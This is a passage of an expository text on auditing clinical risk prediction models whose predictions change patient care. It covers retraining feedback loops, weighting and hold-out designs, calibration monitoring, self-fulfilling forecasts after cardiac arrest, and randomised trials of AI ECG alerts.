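In the first year the auditor expects 300 readmissions, counts 200 and asks for a correction. The retrained model predicts 20%, so the patients fall below the cut-off, their support stops, and readmissions go back to 300. Each audit is arithmetically correct, but acting on the first one leads to 100 more readmissions. The auditor wrongly compares a prediction of *Y*(0), the outcome without support, with a record of *Y*(1), the outcome with it.

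Support also lowers the model's measured discrimination. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a 22% risk, which the model predicts correctly, so they get no support. In the first year, 220 of them return to hospital, compared with 200 of the patients the model ranked above them. The AUROC for all 2,000 patients is 0.48, but would have been 0.55 if nobody had received support.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this cycle in general form. They call it naive updating: developers fit a new score to recent outcomes and put it in place of the old score, although the old score had influenced those outcomes. Write *h*(*ρ*) for the risk that patients turn out to have when doctors act on a score of *ρ*. With perfect retraining, each new score is

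*ρ*(new) = *h*(*ρ*(old))

A higher score brings more help, so *h* slopes downward and exactly one score reproduces itself. If *h* slopes gently enough, the scores settle at that value. If its slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they started at the self-reproducing score.

Retraining can do harm even when the scores settle instead of swinging. Suppose help increases with the score, lowering a patient's risk by half the score, and the risk without help is again 30%. The first score is 30%, and help brings the actual risk down to 15%. Retraining then gives scores of 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%. At 20% the model is perfectly calibrated, because that score prompts just enough help to bring a 30% risk down to 20%. It would pass a calibration audit, although the original model, which would fail one, kept the readmission rate at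 15%. The theorem assumes that help changes smoothly with the score. A strict cut-off breaks that assumption, but the yearly table shows the same swing between two values.

Liley and colleagues also prove that a better-fitting method can perform worse in use than the one it replaces, so a hospital might reject an improvement. They assume that each new version is trained only on data from the latest period. Developers who kept the records from before the programme would largely avoid this problem, though those records become less representative as treatments and patients change. The paper discusses more complex modelling, a permanent hold-out group and controlled interventions as possible solutions.

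### Estimating the risk without support

Telling the model who received support is the simplest way to account for it, but this can produce misleading predictions. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that includes blood pressure medication as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, PREDICT gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. Stopping her tablets would not lower her actual risk like this; the prediction falls because people who take them are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. A model built only from untreated people would not fix the problem, because it would also give her about 11%, a figure that probably comes from people healthier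 than she is.

A model that ignores treatment estimates patients' risk under current care, whatever mix of treatments that includes. A low estimate may therefore mean that treatment works. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had sent those patients home because of the low score, the patients would have missed the intensive treatment that probably explained it.

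What the auditor needs is a counterfactual risk, P(*Y*(0) = 1), for the whole group. Weighting can recover it from the unsupported patients. Each unsupported patient (*A* = 0) gets a weight of

1 / P(*A* = 0 | *X*)

These weights work like those for the randomly tested heart patients. If only a quarter of similar patients went without support, each patient in that quarter counts four times.

The derivation is short. Take all patients with features *X* and average the quantity (1 − *A*)*Y*, which is zero for anyone supported. The result is

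P(*A* = 0 | *X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 0)

For unsupported patients, *Y* is *Y*(0). Suppose that, among patients with the same *X*, support does not depend on anything else that predicts readmission. Then P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A* = 0) equals P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*). The weight cancels the factor P(*A* = 0 | *X*) and leaves P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*). Averaging over the *X* values of all patients gives P(*Y*(0) = 1).

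Suppose a model predicts a 28% risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients. Without extra support, the true risk is 20% for the 600 who live with family and 40% for the 400 who live alone, so the model is right on average. Nurses support a third of the patients who live with family and three-quarters of those who live alone.

| | Unsupported patients | Readmissions among them | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted readmissions |
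|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with family | 400 | 80 | 1.5 | 600 | 120 |
| Living alone | 100 | 40 | 4 | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 500 | 120 | | 1,000 | 280 |

The unsupported patients' readmission rate is 24% without weights, which makes the model seem to over-predict, and 28% with them. To check calibration across the whole range of predicted risk, an auditor repeats the calculation within each band.

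The method fails if nurses had unrecorded reasons for offering support. Kaiser let clinicians add patients for such reasons, including homelessness, which health records capture poorly. Between July 2017 and December 2018, clinicians added 2,924 of 221,400 low-risk patients.

A later Kaiser study suggests how large the resulting error can be. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the usual-care group returned to hospital, a difference that chance could explain. Before the trial, case managers had picked some similar patients for the programme. After the researchers weighted and adjusted for recorded features, those patients were 15% more likely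 to return or die than the ones left out (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). In the trial, patients in the programme were 7% less likely to return or die than those in usual care. The programme's phone calls and medication checks are unlikely to have caused the higher rate before the trial. The case managers had presumably chosen patients who worried them, for reasons that the adjustment could not capture.

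Weighting also requires some unsupported patients at every level of risk, and a strict cut-off leaves none above it. If everyone at 25% or above receives support, P(*A* = 0 | *X*) is zero for a patient at 40%, and her weight would be one divided by zero. More data would not help, because unsupported patients at 15% are not comparable to her, however many there are. Probabilities close to zero also cause problems, since an unsupported patient with a probability of 1% counts 100 times and can shift the estimate substantially on her own.

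Case managers in Kaiser's programme enrolled only 35.7% of the patients above the cut-off, and the rest received little or no support. Using the rest as the unsupported group would meet the requirement for unsupported patients at high risk, but it would break the requirement that nothing unrecorded influenced support. These patients either declined or did not answer after up to three calls. On average they were 1.6 years older than those who enrolled and slightly more ill at discharge, and they had fewer long-term illnesses. An auditor can adjust for those differences, but not for whether someone has a relative to answer the phone. Some may have missed the calls because they were already back in hospital, in which case the readmission caused the lack of support.

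### Just above and just below the cut-off

Although the cut-off prevents weighting, it allows regression discontinuity, which the Stanford researchers applied to deterioration alerts. The analyst fits one line to the readmission rates of patients with a predicted risk below 25% and another to the rates of those above it, then measures the gap between the lines at 25%. The line for patients below the cut-off, extended to 25%, estimates the readmission risk of a patient at the cut-off without support.

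The design depends on nobody being able to move a patient across the cut-off deliberately. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that a patient who knew that high scores bring extra help might exaggerate her symptoms at the discharge interview. Patients just above the cut-off would then differ from those just below in how much they wanted help. Patients have little opportunity to influence Kaiser's score this way, since its inputs are mostly laboratory results, diagnoses and dates. When clinicians added low-risk patients by hand, the researchers still counted those patients as low-risk, so the additions would slightly shrink the measured effect but not create a false one.

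The estimate of 2.7 fewer readmissions per 100 patients measures the effect of being assigned to extra care, and most of the patients assigned never enrolled. After allowing for enrolment, Marafino and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.8 points. The apparent fall in deaths is much less certain. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero, deaths did not fall among patients above the cut-off as a whole, and the interval for the estimate that allows for enrolment runs from 3.1 points lower to 0.9 higher.

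All of this applies to patients with a risk near 25%. The 45% cut-off can't show whether the programme as a whole helps sicker patients, because patients on both sides of it were already in the programme. The only planned difference was more intensive calling above the cut-off, but enrolled patients above it had 5.82 contacts on average, compared with 5.64 for those below. With so little extra support, a small effect was to be expected. The before-and-after comparison for high-risk patients is more relevant. It gives an odds ratio for readmission of 0.97, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.06, which suggests a smaller benefit than at lower risk but doesn't rule out an equal one.

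*Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) warns that the riskiest patients may gain less from such help than patients at lower risk. Someone with advanced heart failure may return to hospital whatever a case manager does. An auditor therefore has no good reason to assume that the 2.7 points apply to a patient whose predicted risk is 60%, or that the model is calibrated there because it is calibrated at 25%.

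### Hold-out groups

A hospital has to withhold support at random from some patients far above the cut-off to learn what their risk is without it. Those patients' outcomes show *Y*(0) directly, and developers can retrain on them without starting the cycle that Liley and colleagues describe.

The number of patients needed depends mostly on how large an effect the hospital wants to detect. If support cut readmissions from 30% to 20%, as in the invented example, 290 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Kaiser's published effect was much smaller, a fall of 2.5 percentage points from 26.9%. The next table is based on that fall and an assumed 2,200 eligible patients a month, about the number Kaiser recorded above its cut-off in late 2017 and 2018.

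| Share held out | Patients left without support | Readmissions that support would have prevented | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 120 | 4 months |
| 10% | 2,700 | 68 | 12 months |
| 5% | 2,600 | 65 | 24 months |

Reducing the hold-out share from a half to a tenth spares about 2,100 patients but adds eight months to the wait. Reducing it from a tenth to a twentieth spares almost nobody and doubles the wait, because at such small shares the precision depends almost entirely on the number of patients held out. If the true effect is 1.8 points, as the odds ratio implies, every figure for patients and time roughly doubles.

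If the comparison group is too small, some patients go without help and it may still be unclear whether the help works. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, a randomised trial in Singapore, found readmission rates of 28.5% with support and 33.4% without. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, and the confidence interval ran from 11.2 points lower with support to 1.3 points higher.

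Checking the model requires a different sample size from checking the programme. With 2,700 held-out patients, an auditor could estimate their overall readmission rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. If the auditor split those patients into ten bands of predicted risk, the margin of error for each band would be more than five points, too wide to detect a modest calibration error.

The ethical case for a hold-out group is strongest when nobody knows whether the support works, or when there isn't enough of it for everyone. The 2025 Kaiser trial met both conditions. The programme did not normally cover low-risk patients, so the trial gave about half of them extra support and the rest their usual care. Withholding an established programme from people at 60% risk is much harder to defend, particularly once a study has found that it prevents readmissions.

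One intermediate design is a lottery among patients near the cut-off. Kaiser based its cut-off on the number of staff, so it could have held a lottery among patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 30% and made the same number of calls. Some patients at 28% would have lost support, and some at 22% would have gained it. Kaiser could then have compared outcomes across that whole range instead of only at the cut-off, though it would still have had no evidence about the sickest patients. Clinicians should be able to overrule the lottery when they see a clear need, provided that the analysis keeps each patient in the group the lottery assigned.

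The usual-care group in the 2025 trial also made it possible to check a weaker kind of evidence, the change in readmissions over time. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it, and the researchers present this as a sign that the programme may be working. But only half the patients in the trial were assigned to the programme, and their readmission rate was 6% lower than the other half's. That difference accounts for a fall of about 3% in the combined ratio, which fell by 19%, so most of the change must have had another cause. Without the usual-care group, the hospital could easily have credited all of it to the programme.

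### Monitoring while support continues

A hospital that can't run a hold-out group can still follow the patients who receive no extra support during ordinary care. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) work out when a hospital can safely monitor a model using only these patients.

The AUROC and the overall error rate can mislead when measured only on untreated patients, because both depend on the mix of scores and untreated patients mostly have low ones. If nurses began giving extra care to more of the high-scoring patients, the AUROC among the remaining patients would change even though the model and the patients' underlying risks had not. Feng and colleagues instead monitor calibration, using the rate of the outcome at each score. A change in the number of untreated patients at a given score does not by itself alter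 the outcome rate among them.

This works if treatment depends only on the score and on other recorded features that the monitor takes into account. It also works under a weaker condition that the paper introduces, time-constant selection bias. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have a 20% risk without support, but nurses pick the most worrying ones for support, so the rate among the rest is 17% and the monitor is three points too low. If the gap is still three points next year and the monitor shows 22%, the true rate has risen to 25%, so the error cancels when the auditor looks only at change. But if nurses stop using their own judgement and follow only the score, the gap closes, and the monitor shows a rise to 20% even though the patients' risk hasn't changed.

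Feng and colleagues decided against inverse weighting because reliable false-alarm rates would require knowing each patient's exact chance of going untreated, and that chance shifts as clinicians' trust in the software changes.

Their method uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart. In essence, it compares each untreated patient's outcome with the rate normally seen at that score and adds the difference to a running total. Chance differences tend to cancel out, while a lasting shift builds up. For example, if 100 untreated patients a month have a score of 20% but their true risk rises to 25%, the total grows by about five readmissions a month. One month's excess is hardly more than the usual random variation of four, but after six months the total is about 30, three times what chance would typically produce. The method raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. It recalculates this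 limit as patients arrive to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a chosen level.

In simulations, clinicians' over-trust in the model could delay the detection of a fault. If clinicians treat half of the high scorers, the untreated half still provide outcomes for checking the model. If they treat 95%, the monitoring chart includes only a tenth as many patients. If they treat everyone above a strict cut-off, the chart includes no high scorers at all, so it could run for years without an alarm while the model's predictions for the sickest patients were badly wrong.

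Feng and colleagues then applied the chart to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records from a group of hospitals. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the calculator was kept fixed. A continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated. Retraining can therefore help if the calculator still predicts the risk without extra treatment. The method requires separate patients for retraining and monitoring, because otherwise earlier outcomes would affect both the new scores and the test of them.

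To use these charts, an auditor must already know that predictions may change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test of whether they do, which a developer can run before building a model. For each case, a virtual coin toss decides whether the prediction is "yes" or "no". The developer then waits and compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. Since chance alone decided the predictions, a real difference in outcomes must come from the predictions and what people did about them.

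The paper gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group, where *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the outcome rates after a "no" and a "yes":

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] / [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²]

The constant 3.841 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 30% and 20%, *N* is 144. That is about half of the 290 given earlier for a hold-out group, because the formula gives the size at which the expected difference just reaches significance. A study that small would detect the effect about half the time.

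Gower-Winter and Krempl checked the formula in simulations with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases per group, repeating each combination of rates 25 times. Ten cases per group were enough to detect a difference when the rates were far apart, but even 10,000 were too few when the rates were nearly equal. They also added artificial effects to real datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes datasets, and tried the method on records from a recommendation system, but they have not tested it on patients.

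The test would be hard to use on patients in this form. Random predictions would label some people at 60% risk as safe to send home without support, and a nurse who noticed an absurd label would ignore it, hiding the effect the test is meant to detect. A hospital could instead randomise whether staff see the model's real score. The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If seeing the score prevented readmissions among patients near 25% risk and caused as many among patients who lost out on a case manager's time, the overall rates would match and the test would miss both effects. The hospital would have to compare outcomes within each band of risk, with enough patients in every band.

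## Predictions of death that change who is treated

A forecast of death can look right because doctors respond to it by stopping treatment. A readmission score can have the opposite problem and look wrong because the help it triggers keeps patients out of hospital. Forecasts of death affect treatment in this way most often in intensive care, where doctors have to predict whether a patient in a coma will recover. They mostly rely on tests and guidelines rather than AI, but a model trained on their records will have the same problem, because some of the recorded deaths will have followed a decision to stop treatment.

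### Forecasts after cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen, and many patients stay unconscious after doctors restart the heart. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* reports that withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, where 40–80% of comatose survivors have life support withdrawn.

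*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose tests after a cardiac arrest suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The paper says this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out. In the hospital records examined in *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients because of such a forecast, and 68 of them died in hospital. An auditor would score the forecasts as 99% accurate, but might have found a similar figure if the doctors had chosen those patients at random.

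*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a forecast "transformative" if acting on it changes the outcome, and "operative" if acting on it changes only how the outcome comes about. The forecast about Hans was operative if he would have died even with life support, and transformative if he would have recovered. His record is the same in both cases because it contains only his outcome without life support.

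### Countries where doctors rarely withdraw support

South Korean doctors seldom withdraw life support, so their patients' outcomes show what happens when treatment continues after a forecast of a poor outcome. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry to test the European guidelines. Under these guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours, then check for six signs of severe brain damage. Two or more signs make a poor outcome likely. With fewer than two, the forecast is indeterminate, and doctors should keep observing the patient.

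The study covered 660 unsedated patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day. Six months later, 108 of them (16.4%) had recovered well enough to live independently. The registry did not record one of the six signs, a type of prolonged muscle jerking. The table lists the other five, with the two kinds of brain scan shown separately.

| Sign | Patients with the sign | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
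| Pupils and corneas do not react | 281 | 0 |
| No response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve in either arm | 96 | 0 |
| Severely abnormal brain waves | 122 | 0 |
| Widespread swelling on an MRI scan | 220 | 0 |
| High blood level of a protein from damaged nerve cells | 245 | 3 |
| Widespread swelling on a CT scan | 174 | 9 |
| Two or more signs | about 321 | 0 |

None of the approximately 321 patients with two signs recovered, although the true recovery rate could still be as high as 1.1%. Single signs were less reliable. If doctors had withdrawn support because of the CT scan alone, nine people who recovered would have died, and their deaths would have seemed to confirm the forecast. *Prognostic value of somatosensory evoked potential in cardiac arrest patients* (2020), which used the same registry, found that none of 127 patients without the nerve response recovered, but 3 of 103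 without brainstem reflexes did. Even in Korea, doctors may treat patients less intensively when they expect them to do badly, so their expectations may have had some effect on these numbers.

In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened to patients if doctors had not withdrawn their life support. For 497 patients from two international trials, they looked for similar patients in the Korean registry and an Italian study, where doctors had continued support. They matched patients on the number of poor signs and on features such as age and how long the heart had stopped. Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two poor signs, and none of their matches recovered. This suggests that these 303 patients would have had little or no chance of an independent life if support had continued.

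The results were very different when the researchers matched patients regardless of how many signs they had. Only one of the 298 trial patients with a Korean match recovered, compared with 55 of the 298 Koreans (18%). None of the 166 with an Italian match recovered, compared with 43 of the 166 Italians (26%). The paper's abstract gives 18–26% as the recovery rate for patients with an indeterminate forecast, but those counts include patients with two or more signs, none of whom recovered. Without them, the rates are about 37% for the Koreans and 46% for the Italians.

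Those rates probably overstate how many recoveries withdrawal prevented. The matching did not account for whether a patient had woken up, and the trial doctors withdrew support after a median of six days. Youn and colleagues' counts imply that at least 69 of the 339 recovered patients in the Korean comparison pool were awake by the fourth day, so no doctor would have been considering withdrawal for them. The trial doctors may also have had unrecorded reasons for pessimism. Still, among Youn and colleagues' patients, who were all unconscious on the fourth day, about a third of those with fewer than two signs recovered. Withdrawing support from patients like these would very likely prevent some recoveries. Doctors do make such decisions. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a cohort in which doctors limited treatment early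 in about a third of patients with an indeterminate forecast.

A smaller piece of evidence supports the opposite conclusion. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that doctors at one centre continued support for some patients despite poor findings, followed them long-term and saw no unexpected late recoveries. This agrees with the Korean results for patients with clear signs of brain damage, but it provides little evidence about patients with an indeterminate forecast.

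### Asking experts what would have happened

Where doctors often withdraw life support, researchers can ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, did this for 1,431 patients who had died at a Pittsburgh centre. Doctors had withdrawn support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological forecast. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors may have held back some treatments. Three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

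In 518 cases (36%), every expert put the chance below 1%. In 227 (16%), every expert put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 686 (48%) they disagreed. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 203 cases, but all of them did in only 18.

The experts did well on 30 hidden test cases in which the patient had recovered, giving a median estimate of the chance of recovery above 50%. But there were no such checks for patients who had died, and the experts knew of those deaths when they made their estimates. They had also trained in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistaken forecasts. Without their estimates, however, the data would show only that between 26% and 86% of all comatose patients at the centre had the potential to recover, depending on whether none or all of the 1,431 could have done so.

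The timing of withdrawal is another reason for concern. The patients who woke took a median of 47 hours to do so, and a quarter took more than 91. For patients with a poor neurological forecast, withdrawal came after a median of 76 hours, but for a quarter of them it came within 37 hours.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback, but the model would then depend mostly on patients whose treatment continued, usually because they looked more likely to recover. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a model could also become outdated. Suppose a hospital denies an artificial lung to stem-cell transplant patients because a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital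 will not find out, because none of them receives it.

Clinical trial researchers can at least keep forecasts from biasing the comparison between treatments. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* delays the forecast until 72 hours and assigns it to an outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. Patients in both groups should then be judged by the same standard, though mistaken forecasts will still go undetected in both.

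### How a harmful model can keep a good AUROC

Doctors also use forecasts to decide who should start a treatment. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose hypothetical radiotherapy centre appeared earlier, published a fuller analysis in *Patterns* in 2025 of when a policy of this kind harms patients without lowering the model's AUROC.

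In their simplified setting, a single feature *X* divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors ignore *X* and treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same.

Here *Y* = 1 means that the patient survives. The AUROC is certain to stay level or rise if treatment never lowers survival in either group:

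P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*) ≥ P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*) for both values of *X*

The model harms a group if a treatment was working for that group and doctors stopped giving it after the model was introduced. These conditions are easily met, for example when doctors once gave everyone a useful treatment and now withhold it from patients with a poor forecast who were benefiting. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was before its introduction, so even an excellent validation study does not protect against this harm.

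In a hypothetical example, a hospital initially treats everyone in two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 40 patients survive with treatment, but only 20 would survive without it. In group B, 70 survive either way. The model correctly predicts 40% survival for A and 70% for B. The hospital then treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%, so group A loses its treatment and 20 more of its patients die.

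The next table works out the AUROC by pairing survivors with patients who died and counting ties as half.

| Pairs | Everyone treated | Only group B treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor from B, death from A (correct order) | 70 × 60 = 4,200 | 70 × 80 = 5,600 |
| Both from the same group (tie) | 40 × 60 + 70 × 30 = 4,500 | 20 × 80 + 70 × 30 = 3,700 |
| Survivor from A, death from B (wrong order) | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
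| Total | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| AUROC | (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900 = 0.65 | (5,600 + 1,850) ÷ 9,900 = 0.75 |

Group A's survival has halved, and the model now seems better at predicting who will live. The hospital has also treated the wrong group, since group B gains nothing from the treatment.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. The reverse also occurs, when a model improves care and its AUROC falls. Because only one group's care changes in this setting, an auditor who knows the earlier policy can work out which of the two has happened:

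| Whom doctors treat after the model arrives | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The example belongs in the first row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to check a model after a hospital has introduced it without a proper trial. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before introducing a model, and the paper leaves the more complicated cases, in which hospitals treated only some patients, to future work.

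### What calibration can reveal

Checking calibration would expose the problem in the example, because the model predicts 40% survival for group A and only 20% now survive. This is an instance of the theorem mentioned at the start, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any group's survival rate. If the model was calibrated before, its prediction for each group equals that group's old survival rate, and if it is calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the new rate, so the two rates are equal. For a group whose treatment has changed, one rate is P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*) and the other is P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*), which are equal only if the treatment has no effect on the group's survival rate. So for each group, either doctors are treating patients as they did before, or the change in treatment made no difference to how many survived.

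The theorem should not reassure an auditor who sees good calibration only after the model's introduction. Suppose the developers respond to the mismatch by retraining the model on the latest outcomes. It now predicts 20% survival for group A, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. The new version is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.75. It has changed no treatment decisions, but only because doctors had already stopped treating group A in response to the first version. Recent records contain no treated patients from group A, so they cannot show that treatment would double the group's survival.

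In practice, patients with the same score differ in other ways. A policy could prevent some deaths among them and cause an equal number, leaving the survival rate at that score unchanged. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to patients who differ in a single feature.

The European Medicines Agency's advice and the FDA's principles for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that this focus cannot protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling predictions. They think the best test is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares average outcomes. In the example, 55% of patients would survive if their caregivers did not have the model, and 45% if they did. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and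 one that randomised caregivers would need somewhat more patients.

### A trial of randomised alerts

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan that randomised warnings from software that estimates a patient's risk of death from an ECG. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors, and a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describes it as randomising individual patients. Doctors received an AI report for each patient in the alert group, and a warning if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of the hospital patients scored that high. The control group received usual care.

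The primary endpoint was death from any cause within 90 days. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing mortality as its primary aim.

| Outcome within 90 days | Alert | Control | Hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Death, patients with high-risk ECGs | | | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
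| Cardiac death, patients with high-risk ECGs | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients die over time, so 0.83 means the death rate was 17% lower in the alert group. The upper confidence limit was 0.99, and a handful of extra deaths in that group would have pushed it past 1. If the groups were about equal in size, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it found. Trials with so little power tend to overestimate the effect when they find one.

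The researchers had planned the high-risk analysis in advance, and its result makes sense because the alert should mainly help patients whose doctors received a warning. Those patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. The apparent 93% reduction in cardiac deaths is much less reliable, because the very wide confidence interval suggests that the alert group probably had only one or two such deaths.

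It is also unclear how the alerts saved lives. The software had scored the control patients too, so they served as a hold-out group for checking its predictions. Among them, high scores were associated with deaths from sepsis and cancer as well as from heart disease. The alert therefore indicated that a patient was in danger but not what to treat, and Lin and colleagues say the precise mechanism remains to be established. Many of the researchers could also benefit financially from use of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

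A second trial of the same alert would be valuable, but related studies from 2025 and 2026 tested other things. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) randomised a different ECG alert, which looks for a weakly pumping heart. Mortality was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17% of patients in both groups, so the alert apparently changed care very little. This result doesn't contradict the earlier trial, but it shows that delivering an ECG alert to a doctor is not enough to reduce deaths. Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*, used past records to predict death within a year but did not test whether an alert would prevent it. Lin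 and colleagues' trial was still the only one in the 2026 review of decision support to report a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

### What random assignment can and cannot show

Because the trial assigned patients to the two groups at random, the difference in deaths estimates the average effect of sending the alert in those hospitals. This estimate reflects everything that followed the alert, including extra monitoring and transfers to intensive care, and it includes patients whose doctors ignored the warning.

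The trial's death counts do not show whether each decision was right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 high-risk patients die without an alert and 80 die with one. The alert may have saved 20 people and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 50 and led to fatal complications in 30 who would otherwise have lived. In principle, it could have saved as many as 100 and fatally harmed 80. Such extremes are unlikely, but the death counts alone cannot rule them out, because each patient's outcome is known only with the alert or only without it.

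Randomising individual patients can also distort the comparison, since the same doctor may treat patients in both groups. A doctor who learns from the alerts to take certain ECGs more seriously may give better care to control patients too, which would make the alerts' effect look smaller. If alerted patients fill the last intensive care beds, control patients may do worse, which would make the effect look larger. Randomising doctors or whole hospitals reduces these problems but requires more patients, because people treated by the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

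Assigning the withdrawal of life support at random would rarely be acceptable. A hospital could more easily randomise whether doctors see an AI forecast, and leave the decision to them and the family. Such a trial would show whether showing doctors the forecast changed how many patients recovered, though not whether Hans would have woken up.

### Death as an audit outcome

Death is much harder to misclassify than sepsis. Whether a death is counted doesn't depend on a doctor ordering a blood culture or an auditor interpreting the patient's notes. Counting deaths from every cause also avoids disputes over what killed someone. In the single-blind Taiwanese trial, some of the researchers reviewed the medical records themselves. If they knew a patient's group, that could have influenced how they classified the cause of death, but could hardly have affected whether they counted the patient as dead.

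The main drawback is that death is usually rare. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17% relative reduction from a death rate of 4.3%. In *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients*, only 0.9% of emergency patients died within 90 days, so detecting the same relative reduction would take about 55,000 per group. Researchers therefore often choose an endpoint that gives an answer sooner. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes another ECG trial, with 43,234 patients, that measured how quickly doctors opened the blocked artery in emergency patients with a major heart attack. The median was 82 minutes with AI and 96 without. Faster treatment is probably good for these patients, but time to treatment is a process measure, so the auditor has to rely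 on other evidence that reducing it saves lives.

Many deaths also have causes that an alert can't affect. If 40 in 1,000 patients die and the alert could influence only 10 of those deaths, preventing three of them would reduce the deaths it could influence by 30% but total deaths by only 7.5%. A trial could easily miss a reduction that small. Counting only the relevant deaths would make the effect easier to detect, but someone would have to decide which deaths were relevant.

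Mortality also doesn't measure how survivors live. Among Lagebrant and colleagues' matched patients with two or more signs of brain damage, 20 of 133 Koreans (15%) and 17 of 69 Italians (25%) were alive after six months, all with severe disability. Every matched patient in the trials, where doctors had withdrawn life support, had died. An audit of deaths alone would count withdrawal as harmful for these patients, while an audit of recovery to independence would find no difference. Which result should guide doctors depends on whether the patient would have wanted to survive with severe disability, which neither audit measures.

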